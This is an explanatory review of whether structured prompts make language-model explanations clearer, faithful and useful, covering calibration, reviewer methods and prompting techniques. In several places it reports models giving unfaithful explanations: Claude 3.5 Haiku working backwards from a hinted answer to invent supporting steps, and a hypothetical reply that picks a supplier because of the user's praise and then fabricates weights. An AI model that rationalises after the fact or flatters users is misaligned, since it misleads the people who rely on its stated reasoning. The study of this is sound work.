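# Does Structured Prompting for Reasoning and Uncertainty Improve Language Model Explanations?

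## What makes a language model's explanation good?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (usually a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write by doing this repeatedly, adding one token at a time. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. It can be just a question, but many people also ask the model to work in steps, give a reason for each step, list its assumptions, or say how sure it is. A prompt that specifies the parts an answer must contain is called a structured prompt.

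People write such prompts because they want to know where an answer came from, and there is no other easy way to find out. Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, compares two scam detectors that both miss a fraudulent text message asking for gift cards. One is a decision tree, a chain of explicit yes-or-no checks, and a developer can find the fault because no check looks for the words "gift cards". The other is a neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, and it has no explicit checks to inspect. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words and captures only a fraction of the computation. Asking the model to explain itself takes seconds and produces plain English.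 It is harder to tell whether the explanation is good, partly because "good" covers several qualities that have little to do with one another.

### Explanations before and after the answer

A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. The obvious way to get one is to ask the model after it has answered. The model then writes its reasons with both the question and its answer in its context. Those reasons cannot have produced the answer, because the answer came first. They may still describe what produced it, but the procedure does not ensure that they do.

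A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In a school problem that Lyu uses as an example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model writes that 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9 eggs and that 9 eggs at $2 make $18, then gives $18 as the answer. Since a language model computes each new word from all the words before it, the steps are part of the input to the answer and can change it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this order "explain-then-predict" and the reverse "predict-then-explain".

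Although the steps can shape the answer, they may not have done so in a given case. Lyu points out that generating text word by word does not guarantee that the final answer comes from the process the steps describe. Anthropic researchers found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now several generations old. When they gave it a hard math problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

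Asking a model for an explanation may also change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models become more or less accurate when a prompt asks for reasons. A user who gets a bare answer and then repeats the question with a request for reasons may get an explanation of a different decision.

Reasoning models complicate the order further. Their developers train them to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user asks for it. Such models are now the norm. OpenAI recommends one, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work, and Anthropic says that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. But according to Anthropic, Claude users can read only a summary of the chain of thought, and many models return no thinking text by default.

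So when a user tells such a model to set out its steps and then conclude, a hidden chain of thought may have already reached the conclusion before the model writes the visible steps, in which case the explanation is in effect written after the answer. This order is not fixed, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as able to write visible text before and between stretches of thinking.

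### Clarity, faithfulness and usefulness

Clarity is how well a reader can tell what an explanation says and why each part is there. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures a similar property, legibility, by scoring from 0 to 4 whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the text. Reasoning can get full marks for legibility even if it is confused or irrelevant to the final answer. A separate score measures whether all the necessary steps are present, and reasoning in a language the user cannot read may still score well on it. Clarity is slightly stricter than legibility, because a reader can find every sentence easy to read and still not know why a particular number is there.

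Long chains of thought tend to be hard to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in them complained of repetition, poor structure and abrupt jumps between steps. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati showed 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning text, 25 people to each kind, and asked for ratings on a five-point scale. For the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", raw text from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 3.46, while short summaries of the same text scored 4.55. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on these materials, the raw R1 text gave the highest accuracy in three of them. The groups were small and the questions were all of one type, but the results are a good reason not to assume that text which helps a model will also be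 easy for a reader to understand.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and criticizes researchers for conflating the two. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge wrongly believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, a more persuasive explanation is more dangerous.

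Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Participants in the study by Bhambri and colleagues gave ratings under the heading "faithfulness", but the statements they rated were about missing steps and agreement with the facts in the passage, neither of which shows what drove the model's answer. Researchers have to test for that indirectly, for instance by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any kind of explanation to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies and loses information. They want the field to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts.

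An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, because a model can accurately report bad reasoning, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the reverse, right answers after faulty reasoning, in an experiment with school-level math problems whose solutions a computer can check exactly. Some of the models learned from solutions in which 10% of the tokens in certain sentences were in random order. They were almost as accurate as models that learned from clean solutions, but none of the reasoning texts they wrote passed the check. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the steps written above it are valid, though the models may still have done useful reasoning internally.

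An explanation is useful if it helps a particular reader do a particular thing, such as deciding whether to rely on an answer or finding an error in it. Lyu cites a study in which only about 20% of model-written explanations helped lay people answer questions they had not seen before.

An explanation can have any one of these qualities and lack the rest. When the hint in Anthropic's experiment was wrong, Claude 3.5 Haiku could still produce a tidy derivation leading to it. Such a derivation is clear, but it misreports how the model got there, and it leaves the reader surer of a mistake. A gentler case is the sum 36 + 59. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Inside the network, Anthropic found one pathway computing the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. The explanation was clear and unfaithful,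 though it would do fine for a child learning to add. (The same model could also be clear and faithful. Its written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched an intermediate step, the square root of 64, that the researchers found in the computation.)

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. A full printout of the arithmetic behind a reply would be as faithful as an explanation can be, but it would run to billions of computations per word, and no customer could read or use it. Lyu gives the less extreme example of a graph that traces relevance through the layers of a network. A developer may understand it perfectly well, but an ordinary user gets nothing from it.

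Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation is useful but good in no other way. Some software highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. In fact, it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result. But the highlights don't show how the model made its decision, and nobody could say why one word is highlighted and its neighbour isn't.

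Herrewijnen and colleagues would object to that last case, since they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, and an argument's quality doesn't depend on its source. Each position seems right for a different task. If a reply cites a clause in a contract, the reader can look it up, whatever led the model to it. But an unfaithful explanation is useless or even harmful to a reader who wants to know how the model will decide the next case.

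The evidence on that second task is fairly encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could predict a model's behavior better when they were given its self-explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that self-explanations are far from complete, but they can't be entirely made up.

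### What stated confidence can match

Many structured prompts also ask how sure the model is. A model's stated confidence is the certainty expressed in its output, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words. Hedges are words that signal doubt, such as "probably" or "I think". Researchers can check stated confidence against two different things, the facts and the model's own certainty.

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Calibration describes a set of answers, so it can hide differences between individual ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated,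 but its confidence scores don't help identify the wrong answers. Real confidence scores are more informative, but they still don't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time, cutting the errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones.

The check against the model's own certainty goes by the name of faithful uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed it. They estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by asking the same question many times. If nearly every reply gives 1961 as Barack Obama's year of birth, intrinsic confidence is high. If the replies wander between 1961 and 1962, it is low, and a reply that flatly states either year gives the wrong impression. Faithful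 uncertainty means that the firmness of the wording fits the intrinsic confidence, answer by answer. Whether the answer is true doesn't come into it. (The same idea appears as "faithful calibration" in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a name that is easy to confuse with calibration proper.)

The two standards can conflict. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a false claim from conspiracy channels and is highly confident of it. The model might have to hedge the claim heavily to be calibrated, but it has to state the claim without hedging to express its uncertainty faithfully. The 2026 paper calls such errors "honest mistakes" and leaves them to be corrected by better knowledge.

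It argues that faithful uncertainty is still worth pursuing because it is achievable. The model already contains everything it needs to report its uncertainty faithfully, whereas it may not be able to reliably separate its true answers from its false ones. This argument seems fair, provided readers understand that "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. That would help readers spot guesses but not errors the model repeats consistently, which may be the more expensive kind for someone about to sign a contract.

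The word "faithful" has two meanings here. Faithful uncertainty means that the model expresses as much confidence as it has, while a faithful explanation gives the reasons that actually led to the answer. A model could hedge exactly as much as its intrinsic confidence warrants and still give reasons that did not influence its answer.

### A supplier recommendation

Take an invented case. A buyer at a small company tells a language model that they have worked with supplier B and liked them, and then asks which supplier to choose. The model replies:

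> Supplier B is the best choice. It scores 8.2, against 7.1 for supplier A. B is fairly reliable and should probably cost less over time.

This is easy to read, and a busy buyer might act on it. A more careful buyer would want to know what the scores measure, where they came from, and whether 1.1 points is a large gap. "Fairly reliable" might refer to delivery dates or to faulty goods, and supplier A might be even more reliable. "Over time" could mean one year or ten. "Should probably" might reflect real doubt about prices or just politeness.

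The buyer said they liked B before asking their question, and the reply doesn't mention this. They might wonder whether the model would have recommended A if they had praised A instead. They might also wonder whether asking the same question tomorrow would produce the same supplier and scores, and how often a supplier that "should probably" cost less actually does.

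## How do reviewers find ambiguous wording and unexplained structure?

The careful buyer found gaps in the reply by reading slowly and asking whatever came to mind. A reviewer works in much the same way, but with a list of known faults and a fixed way to check for each. Several of these methods come from related fields such as translation checking and essay marking.

### The faults to look for

Wording is ambiguous when it allows more than one reading and the reader can't tell which the writer meant. Sometimes a word has two senses. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gives the example "She is worried about the promotion", where the promotion could be a marketing campaign or a better job. Sometimes a reference is unclear. If John argued with the supervisor "and he seemed frustrated", either of them could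 be frustrated. Ambiguity about a word's scope, meaning which other words it applies to, is harder to spot. An order to review "all new and underperforming channels" might cover every new channel plus every underperforming one, or only the channels that are both.

Vague degree words, such as "efficient" or "acceptable", don't specify a threshold, and often don't specify what is being measured. An efficient process might cost little, run quickly or need few staff.

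Hedges confuse readers when it isn't clear what is in doubt. Readers may not even be able to tell whether a phrase is a hedge. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, discuss the sentence "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car". The speaker may be worried that this happened or sorry to report that it did, and only the first meaning expresses doubt. The paper introduced AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs, some ambiguous and some not. In a sample of the ambiguous ones, about 45% of the ambiguities depended on what a speaker would normally mean by a phrase, as in the cat example, and 20% on word sense. The researchers sought variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary text, but a reviewer who checks only for words with two meanings will probably miss many ambiguities.

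An explanation can also have unexplained structure, where each sentence makes sense but the reader can't see why a part is there. Typical cases are a score without a scale, a ranking without criteria, and categories or weights with no reason given, such as an unexplained 40% weight for delivery. Skipped steps are another case. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls them "thought leaps" and notes that they also occur in teaching materials and expert solutions, presumably because experts leave out what seems obvious to them. The opposite fault is including unnecessary steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) compares the number of steps in a model's reasoning with the number the question needs, and separately labels chains that have too few steps, mix irrelevant steps with the necessary ones, or continue after the necessary steps are done.

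### Marking spans and labelling steps

The most direct way to review a text is to highlight the faulty words. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines the procedure. A reviewer receives the text, a list of fault categories, written guidelines and any source material. For each fault, the reviewer records where the words begin and end, which category they fall under and, optionally, why. A reviewer's notes on the supplier reply might look like this.

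| Words marked | Fault | Note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the best choice" | Ranking without criteria | Best on price, quality, delivery or everything together? |
| "scores 8.2, against 7.1" | Score without a scale | Out of what? Is higher better? Who did the scoring? |
| "fairly reliable" | Vague degree word | No threshold, and no matching claim about A. |
| "should probably" | Hedge without an object | Is the doubt about B's prices, A's prices or the size of the orders? |
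| "cost less over time" | Ambiguous comparison | Less than A costs, or less than B costs now? |

When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from two models' instructions, the models' marks agreed less with the researchers' own. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as two sets of marks overlap more, fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1.

Reviewers can't highlight words that are missing from a text, and Kasner and colleagues advise against relying on highlighting to find omissions. For example, the supplier reply never mentions that the buyer had already praised B, and highlighting phrases in the reply would not reveal that.

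Labelling each step is better for finding missing links. The reviewer numbers the claims and notes what each one contributes to the conclusion. In the supplier reply, "Supplier B is the best choice" is the conclusion and the two scores are evidence for it. The reviewer can't tell how to label reliability and cost, which might be what the scores measure or might be extra reasons. If the scores already include them, the reply counts them twice. The reply also doesn't explain why a lead of 1.1 points is enough to make B the best choice.

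Reviewers often disagree about such labels. For *MR-Align* (2025), two PhD students gave each step in a set of reasoning texts one or two labels from a list of 15. Their agreement was 0.51 out of 1 under a strict rule and 0.83 under a looser one that allowed for labels that imply one another. The work took them about nine and twelve hours respectively. A busy reviewer would be better off with four or five labels.

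It also helps to check separately whether a step is present and whether it is done well. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students then checked each analysis for the four steps that the court's method requires. At least 96% of the steps were present under every prompt tested. The students' average ratings of the steps' thoroughness ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. The paper calls the analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow". That seems a bit harsh given those ratings, but the students did find shortcomings that a checklist of headings would have missed.

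### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with a rule for scoring each one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a simple three-point scale on which 2 means satisfactory, clear and specific to the case, while 0 means unacceptable, incorrect or quite unclear. Two raters gave the same score 83.7% of the time. However, a 0 could mean that the explanation is wrong or that it is unclear, and those problems need different fixes. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) avoids this by telling raters to ignore whether the answer is correct. Raters score explanations from 0 to 5 and deduct points for unclear phrasing, redundant steps and unclear transitions, but these deductions are still combined into one score.

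Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, borrowed from the way teachers mark essays and split the judgment into yes-or-no questions. Their rubric recognises three types of explanation, each built on the one before:

- A commentary states the choice and gives a reason for it. To count as good, it must be grammatical, cohesive, coherent, concise, well worded and appropriate for its readers.
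- A justification adds evidence, which must be plausible.
- An argument adds emotive language or qualifiers such as hedges, and the writer's stance must be clear.

The rater starts with the commentary questions and stops at the first level the explanation fails. The researchers considered a criterion called "clarity" but dropped it because every definition they found was too vague. They also left out fidelity, which is close to faithfulness, because it concerns a model's inner workings and they wanted a rubric that would suit any explanation.

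To test the rubric, the researchers collected explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. The tasks were picking the most likely next event in a story, naming a logical fallacy, reading comprehension and grading learners' essays. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each explained their answers to 4,000 questions. Seven people explained their answers to a subset of 440 questions, though three of them did only the two language tasks. This produced 26,420 explanations. Two experts rated 920 of them, and GPT-4o rated those and another 4,140, so the ratings cover about a fifth of the collection.

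The experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the detailed criteria. These figures overstate how often the experts agreed, because the researchers' formula counts two raters who place an explanation one level apart as 67% in agreement. One expert classified 221 explanations as arguments and the other classified 422, and their full counts show that they chose the same type for at most 78% of the explanations. The model Command R+ labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications and still got the highest agreement of any model on the detailed criteria. The researchers noticed this, devised a second measure that penalises such uniform labelling, and used it to choose GPT-4o as the third rater.

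The raters judged few explanations to be bad. Lack of conciseness accounted for 97% of failures among the open models and 99% among the closed ones. The models padded their explanations even though the prompt had told them not to just repeat the question. Bad explanations written by people failed mainly on coherence or grammar.

It would be a mistake to conclude that models write clearly apart from going on too long. None of the rubric's questions asks whether a number has a scale. The supplier reply states a choice, gives a reason, cites figures, takes a stance and is commendably short, so it could well pass as a good argument, with "fairly" and "should probably" as its qualifiers. Someone reviewing recommendations would need to add questions such as these:

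- Does every number have a scale and a source?
- Does every ranking name its criteria?
- Does every hedge name what is in doubt?
- Does every comparison name both sides?

The supplier reply fails at least the first three, and fails the fourth on cost.

Software can check some criteria without any judgment. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) scored explanations of software bugs on six yes-or-no criteria. An explanation passed on readability if a standard formula rated it at or below a twelfth-grade reading level, and on grounding if it referred to at least two specific places in the code. Such checks take little effort to run and give the same result every time, but they are rough. The readability formula depends on the length of words and sentences, so the supplier reply would pass easily.

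### Writing out rival paraphrases

A reviewer who suspects that a sentence is ambiguous can test it fairly decisively by writing two paraphrases, each allowing only one of the readings, and looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If there is one, the reviewer then checks whether the difference would change the reader's decision.

The reply's claim that B "should probably cost less over time" could mean either that B's price will probably fall or that B will probably be cheaper than A over the whole period. If B charges $100 a unit now and $90 next year, while A charges $80 throughout, B's price falls but A is still cheaper. The ambiguity needs fixing because a buyer who cares about cost should choose B if the second reading is true, but A if only the first is.

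Liu and colleagues tested how much such paraphrases affect agreement between readers. Nine crowdworkers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their agreement on ambiguous pairs was 0.12 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with a paraphrase that had one meaning, so much of the earlier disagreement came from workers interpreting the same sentence differently.

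The workers were good at recognising a second reading once they saw it, accepting 96.7% of the correct paraphrases as possible meanings. Thinking of one unprompted is harder. To build AmbiEnt, the researchers recruited 37 linguistics students and assigned two to each generated example. One of the paper's authors then added any readings that both students had missed.

In 2023, models were poor at separating the meanings of ambiguous sentences. GPT-4 produced correct paraphrases and labels for 32% of a sample of ambiguous examples, while 90% of AmbiEnt's own paraphrases and labels passed the same kind of check. Even some of the successes separated the readings without identifying the words that caused the ambiguity. Given the sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and "does not" to the other.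 *Correct-Detect* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B directly whether sentences from AmbiEnt were ambiguous. They recognised between 0% and 21% of the 62 ambiguous ones, depending on the setup.

Ambiguous wording is hard to find partly because rephrasing a sentence requires interpreting it first. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a model's paraphrase of an ambiguous question tends to contain only one of the readings, so the ambiguity disappears. The same can happen when a human reviewer paraphrases. Asking for two conflicting readings of a sentence is therefore safer than asking what it means.

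Newer models seem better, but the evidence is weaker than their high scores suggest. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 business tasks, each containing three of four kinds of ambiguity, and asked models to name the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% of its labels right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3%. The models were told that exactly three kinds were present, so they only had to identify the missing one, and random guessing would score 75%.

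The models did worst on what the researchers call linguistic imprecision, which includes word sense, reference and scope. GPT-5.1 found 64% of those cases and DeepSeek 55%, both below the 75% expected from random picks, while Gemini found 86%. Three management experts who checked 15 of the tasks were right 80% to 93% of the time, and their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.73. This test shows that some models can sort ambiguities into types, but not how often they would notice one in a text that might contain none.

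### Asking a second reader

A reviewer who has spent an hour with an explanation may start to fill its gaps without noticing. To find those gaps, the reviewer can give the text to someone new, without any help, and ask them to restate the conclusion, the reasons and how each reason supports the conclusion. A second reader of the supplier reply might say, "B got a higher score on something, and it's also reliable and cheap." The vague "on something" shows that the explanation didn't make clear what the score measured.

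Researchers have automated versions of this test. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), models read part of the reasoning for a math problem, without the problem or the end of the reasoning, and have to predict the final answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has a weaker model continue a stronger model's unfinished reasoning and counts how often the weaker model succeeds. A weak reader is useful here because a strong one might work out the answer itself, even if the text is badly written. The paper also measures length, repetition and changes of direction.

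The same method works on paper. If the reviewer covers the first sentence of the supplier reply, most readers will correctly guess that it recommends B, but they will be assuming that a high score is good. If the scores measured risk, the same figures would favour A. A correct guess can hide a missing explanation, so it is worth asking second readers why they guessed as they did.

### How far can models replace human reviewers?

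Human review takes time and costs much more than using a model. Kasner and colleagues estimate that marking 1,000 short texts costs about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers call a language model that scores other text a model judge.

Language models judge well when the criteria are specific. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the small model GPT-OSS-20B judged whether pieces of reasoning met 664 separate requirements. It agreed with human raters on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.76). When both the model and the raters named the step a requirement applied to, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time.

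Language models do much worse at finding awkward or unclear wording. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professional translators who marked errors in translated text. The translators' marks matched one another's with an F1 of 0.51, and the models' marks matched the translators' with an F1 of 0.39 to 0.44. For the category "awkward", even the translators hardly agreed with one another, with an F1 of 0.19, and the models scored 0.01 to 0.13. Awkward wording isn't the same as ambiguous wording, but it is probably the closest thing in the study to what a clarity reviewer looks for.

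Human marks are therefore an unreliable standard for judging models. When Kasner and colleagues checked a sample of marks by hand, they judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks to be correct. The models often marked a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and they tended to mark trivial issues such as rounded numbers. A reviewer who uses a model to mark problems should treat its marks as suggestions and expect to discard many of them.

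Model judges are more reliable about averages than about single texts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had two experts and a model judge score reasoning about the outcomes of experiments. The judge's average scores for each model correlated with the two experts' at 0.86 and 0.92 (1 is perfect). On individual pieces of reasoning, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.72, about the same as the 0.65 between the experts themselves. Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern with stronger judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The judges' average ratings put three versions of a prompt in the same order for thoroughness as the law students' did, but overall the judges' ratings aligned only weakly with the students'. Older models did no better on legal texts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges built on Llama and Mixtral mostly reached a kappa of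 only 0.2 to 0.4 with a legal expert, and those figures are uncertain because the study used just 30 documents.

A model judge is a reasonable way to compare two prompts over hundreds of replies, but it is less suited to deciding whether a single reply is clear enough to act on. For that, a buyer would do better to have a model list possible faults and then check each one.

### Why a clean review is no evidence of faithfulness

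Suppose the model rewrites its reply to fix every fault in the notes. The reply now includes the scale for the scores (out of ten), the weights (50% for on-time delivery, 30% for defects and 20% for price) and the source of the figures (last year's orders). It would pass every check above even if the model chose B because of the buyer's praise and made up the weights afterwards. Reviewers who see only the text can't tell whether that happened.

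A reasoning model's hidden chain of thought can also be longer than the text that reviewers see. In the study by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4's visible analyses averaged about 960 to 1,340 tokens, depending on the prompt, while its hidden reasoning averaged about 1,700 to 3,550. Under one prompt, OpenAI's summary of that reasoning was empty half the time. The researchers chose to ignore the hidden reasoning, which is fair when marking legal writing, but high marks are therefore no evidence of how the model reached its decision.

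A review can even lead to new fabricated details. A buyer who finds a score without a scale will ask the model what the score is out of, and the model will almost certainly give an answer, even if there was never a scale.

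## Which prompts draw out explanations, and do they make them clearer?

The buyer can ask for the missing parts in advance instead of questioning the reply afterwards. A prompt can change an explanation in two ways. It makes some continuations more likely, such as a numbered list, and what the model writes in response can affect everything that follows, including the answer.

The table gives a short instruction for each main method, worded for the supplier question. A reasoning model's context usually also includes its hidden chain of thought.

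| Method | Sample instruction | What the final choice can draw on, besides the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | "Think through the choice step by step, then name a supplier." | The model's own steps |
| Worked examples | "Here are three past choices with the reasons for each. Handle this one the same way." | Other people's questions, reasons and answers |
| Reasons first | "Give your reasons, then your choice." | The stated reasons |
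| Answer first | "Name a supplier, then give your reasons." | Nothing more |
| Sub-questions | "List the smaller questions that decide this, answer each one, then choose." | The answers to the smaller questions |
| Critique and revision | "List the three weakest points in your draft, then rewrite it." | The draft and the criticisms |
| Fixed template | "Answer under these headings: evidence, assumptions, claim, confidence." | Whatever stands under the earlier headings |

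Most early papers on these methods measured whether the model got more answers right, and far fewer studies have tested whether readers find the explanations clearer.

### Asking for steps

Many models now write out steps without being asked. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested this on 250 school math questions with a diffusion language model, a type that can fill in words out of order. When the prompt specified only the wording of the last line, 96.4% of replies contained reasoning, and the median length was 277 tokens. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised these figures to 100% and 284 tokens.

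Forbidding steps had a much larger effect. When the model wrote in blocks from left to right, it got 45.7% of the questions right if it could give only an answer, compared with 84.2% with the instruction about the last line and 85.4% with the step-by-step instruction.

Reasoning models often have a setting, separate from the prompt, that controls how much they reason. According to *Exstill* (2026), increasing this setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Adding a step-by-step prompt may make reasoning models perform worse. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites tests on cognitive psychology tasks in which such prompts significantly lowered their performance. The main reason to ask these models for steps is to get some in the visible reply.

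Step-by-step explanations can help people make better decisions, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the explanation itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw the steps were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given little or no explanation, and 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone.

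But GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote steps and 75% when it didn't, so the radiologists also had better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps had no significant effect. This comparison may be too strict, because it removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favored the steps. Radiologists who saw steps followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, much like those who saw the bare diagnosis (25% to 31%), which is weak support for the idea that steps help readers catch errors. The steps also tripled the average length of the text, from 63 words to 189.

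A prompt can limit the length by limiting each step. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that allows at most five words per step, but warns that the model may write more steps instead. Five words also leave little room to say what a number measures.

### Worked examples with reasons

A prompt can include a few solved questions, each with an explanation, before the new question. The model tends to continue the pattern, so the examples can set the length, order and style of its explanation without explicit instructions.

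An early study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), found that the resulting explanations were unreliable. It tested four models, including GPT-3 and two of its successors, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. One set of questions consisted of simple puzzles. For example, a model might read a passage stating, among other facts, that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and then have to answer who hangs out with a student. To explain the answer, the model only had to repeat two sentences from the passage.

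When InstructGPT answered these puzzles before explaining its answers, 95.2% of the explanations supported the answer, but only 51.6% agreed with the passage. When it explained first, 72.8% agreed with the passage, but only 64.8% supported the answer. When text-davinci-002, a stronger model, explained first, 91.6% agreed with the passage and 85.2% supported the answer. In a different set of questions, one explanation said a manga series had 64 chapters, a number that the passage gave for another series.

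This combination is bad for readers because an explanation that fits its answer looks convincing. But checking the facts was worthwhile, since for the InstructGPT puzzles with the explanation last, the explanation's facts and the answer were either both right or both wrong 89.6% of the time.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model and the task. On the puzzles, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 86.9% when the worked examples included reasons. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, InstructGPT's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 41.8% when it had to explain before answering.

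Who writes the reasons also matters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B) using prompts with six worked examples. The reasons in the examples came from people, from the model under test, or from a separate model. This table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No reasons | Model's own reasons | People's reasons | GPT-4o-mini's reasons |
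| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense questions | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 |
| Judging causes in stories | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 |
| School math | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 |

Reasons written by GPT-4o-mini worked better than no reasons on five of the six tasks. A model's own reasons did so on only two, even though each model could see the correct answer when writing them. Human-written reasons, available for two tasks, made little difference to accuracy on one and lowered it slightly on the other.

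Both the presence and the content of the reasons mattered. Accuracy averaged 7.5 points lower with reasons from an unrelated task than with matching reasons. For math, a plain step-by-step prompt with no examples did best, at 80.9%.

Dhaini and colleagues did not measure how clear the models' explanations were. *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025) provides a little evidence on explanation quality, having scored Mistral's and LLaMA3's explanations of 20 cases. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved both models' content scores, but structure depended more on the model than on the prompt. Someone who wants a particular layout should probably ask for it explicitly as well as showing it in the examples.

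### Should the answer come first?

Many readers want the conclusion first, but a model that has to open with its conclusion can't use the reasons it hasn't written yet. Researchers compare answer-first and explanation-first replies using prompts that differ in little else. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), one prompt asks for an explanation "before giving the final numeric result", and the other requires the answer first.

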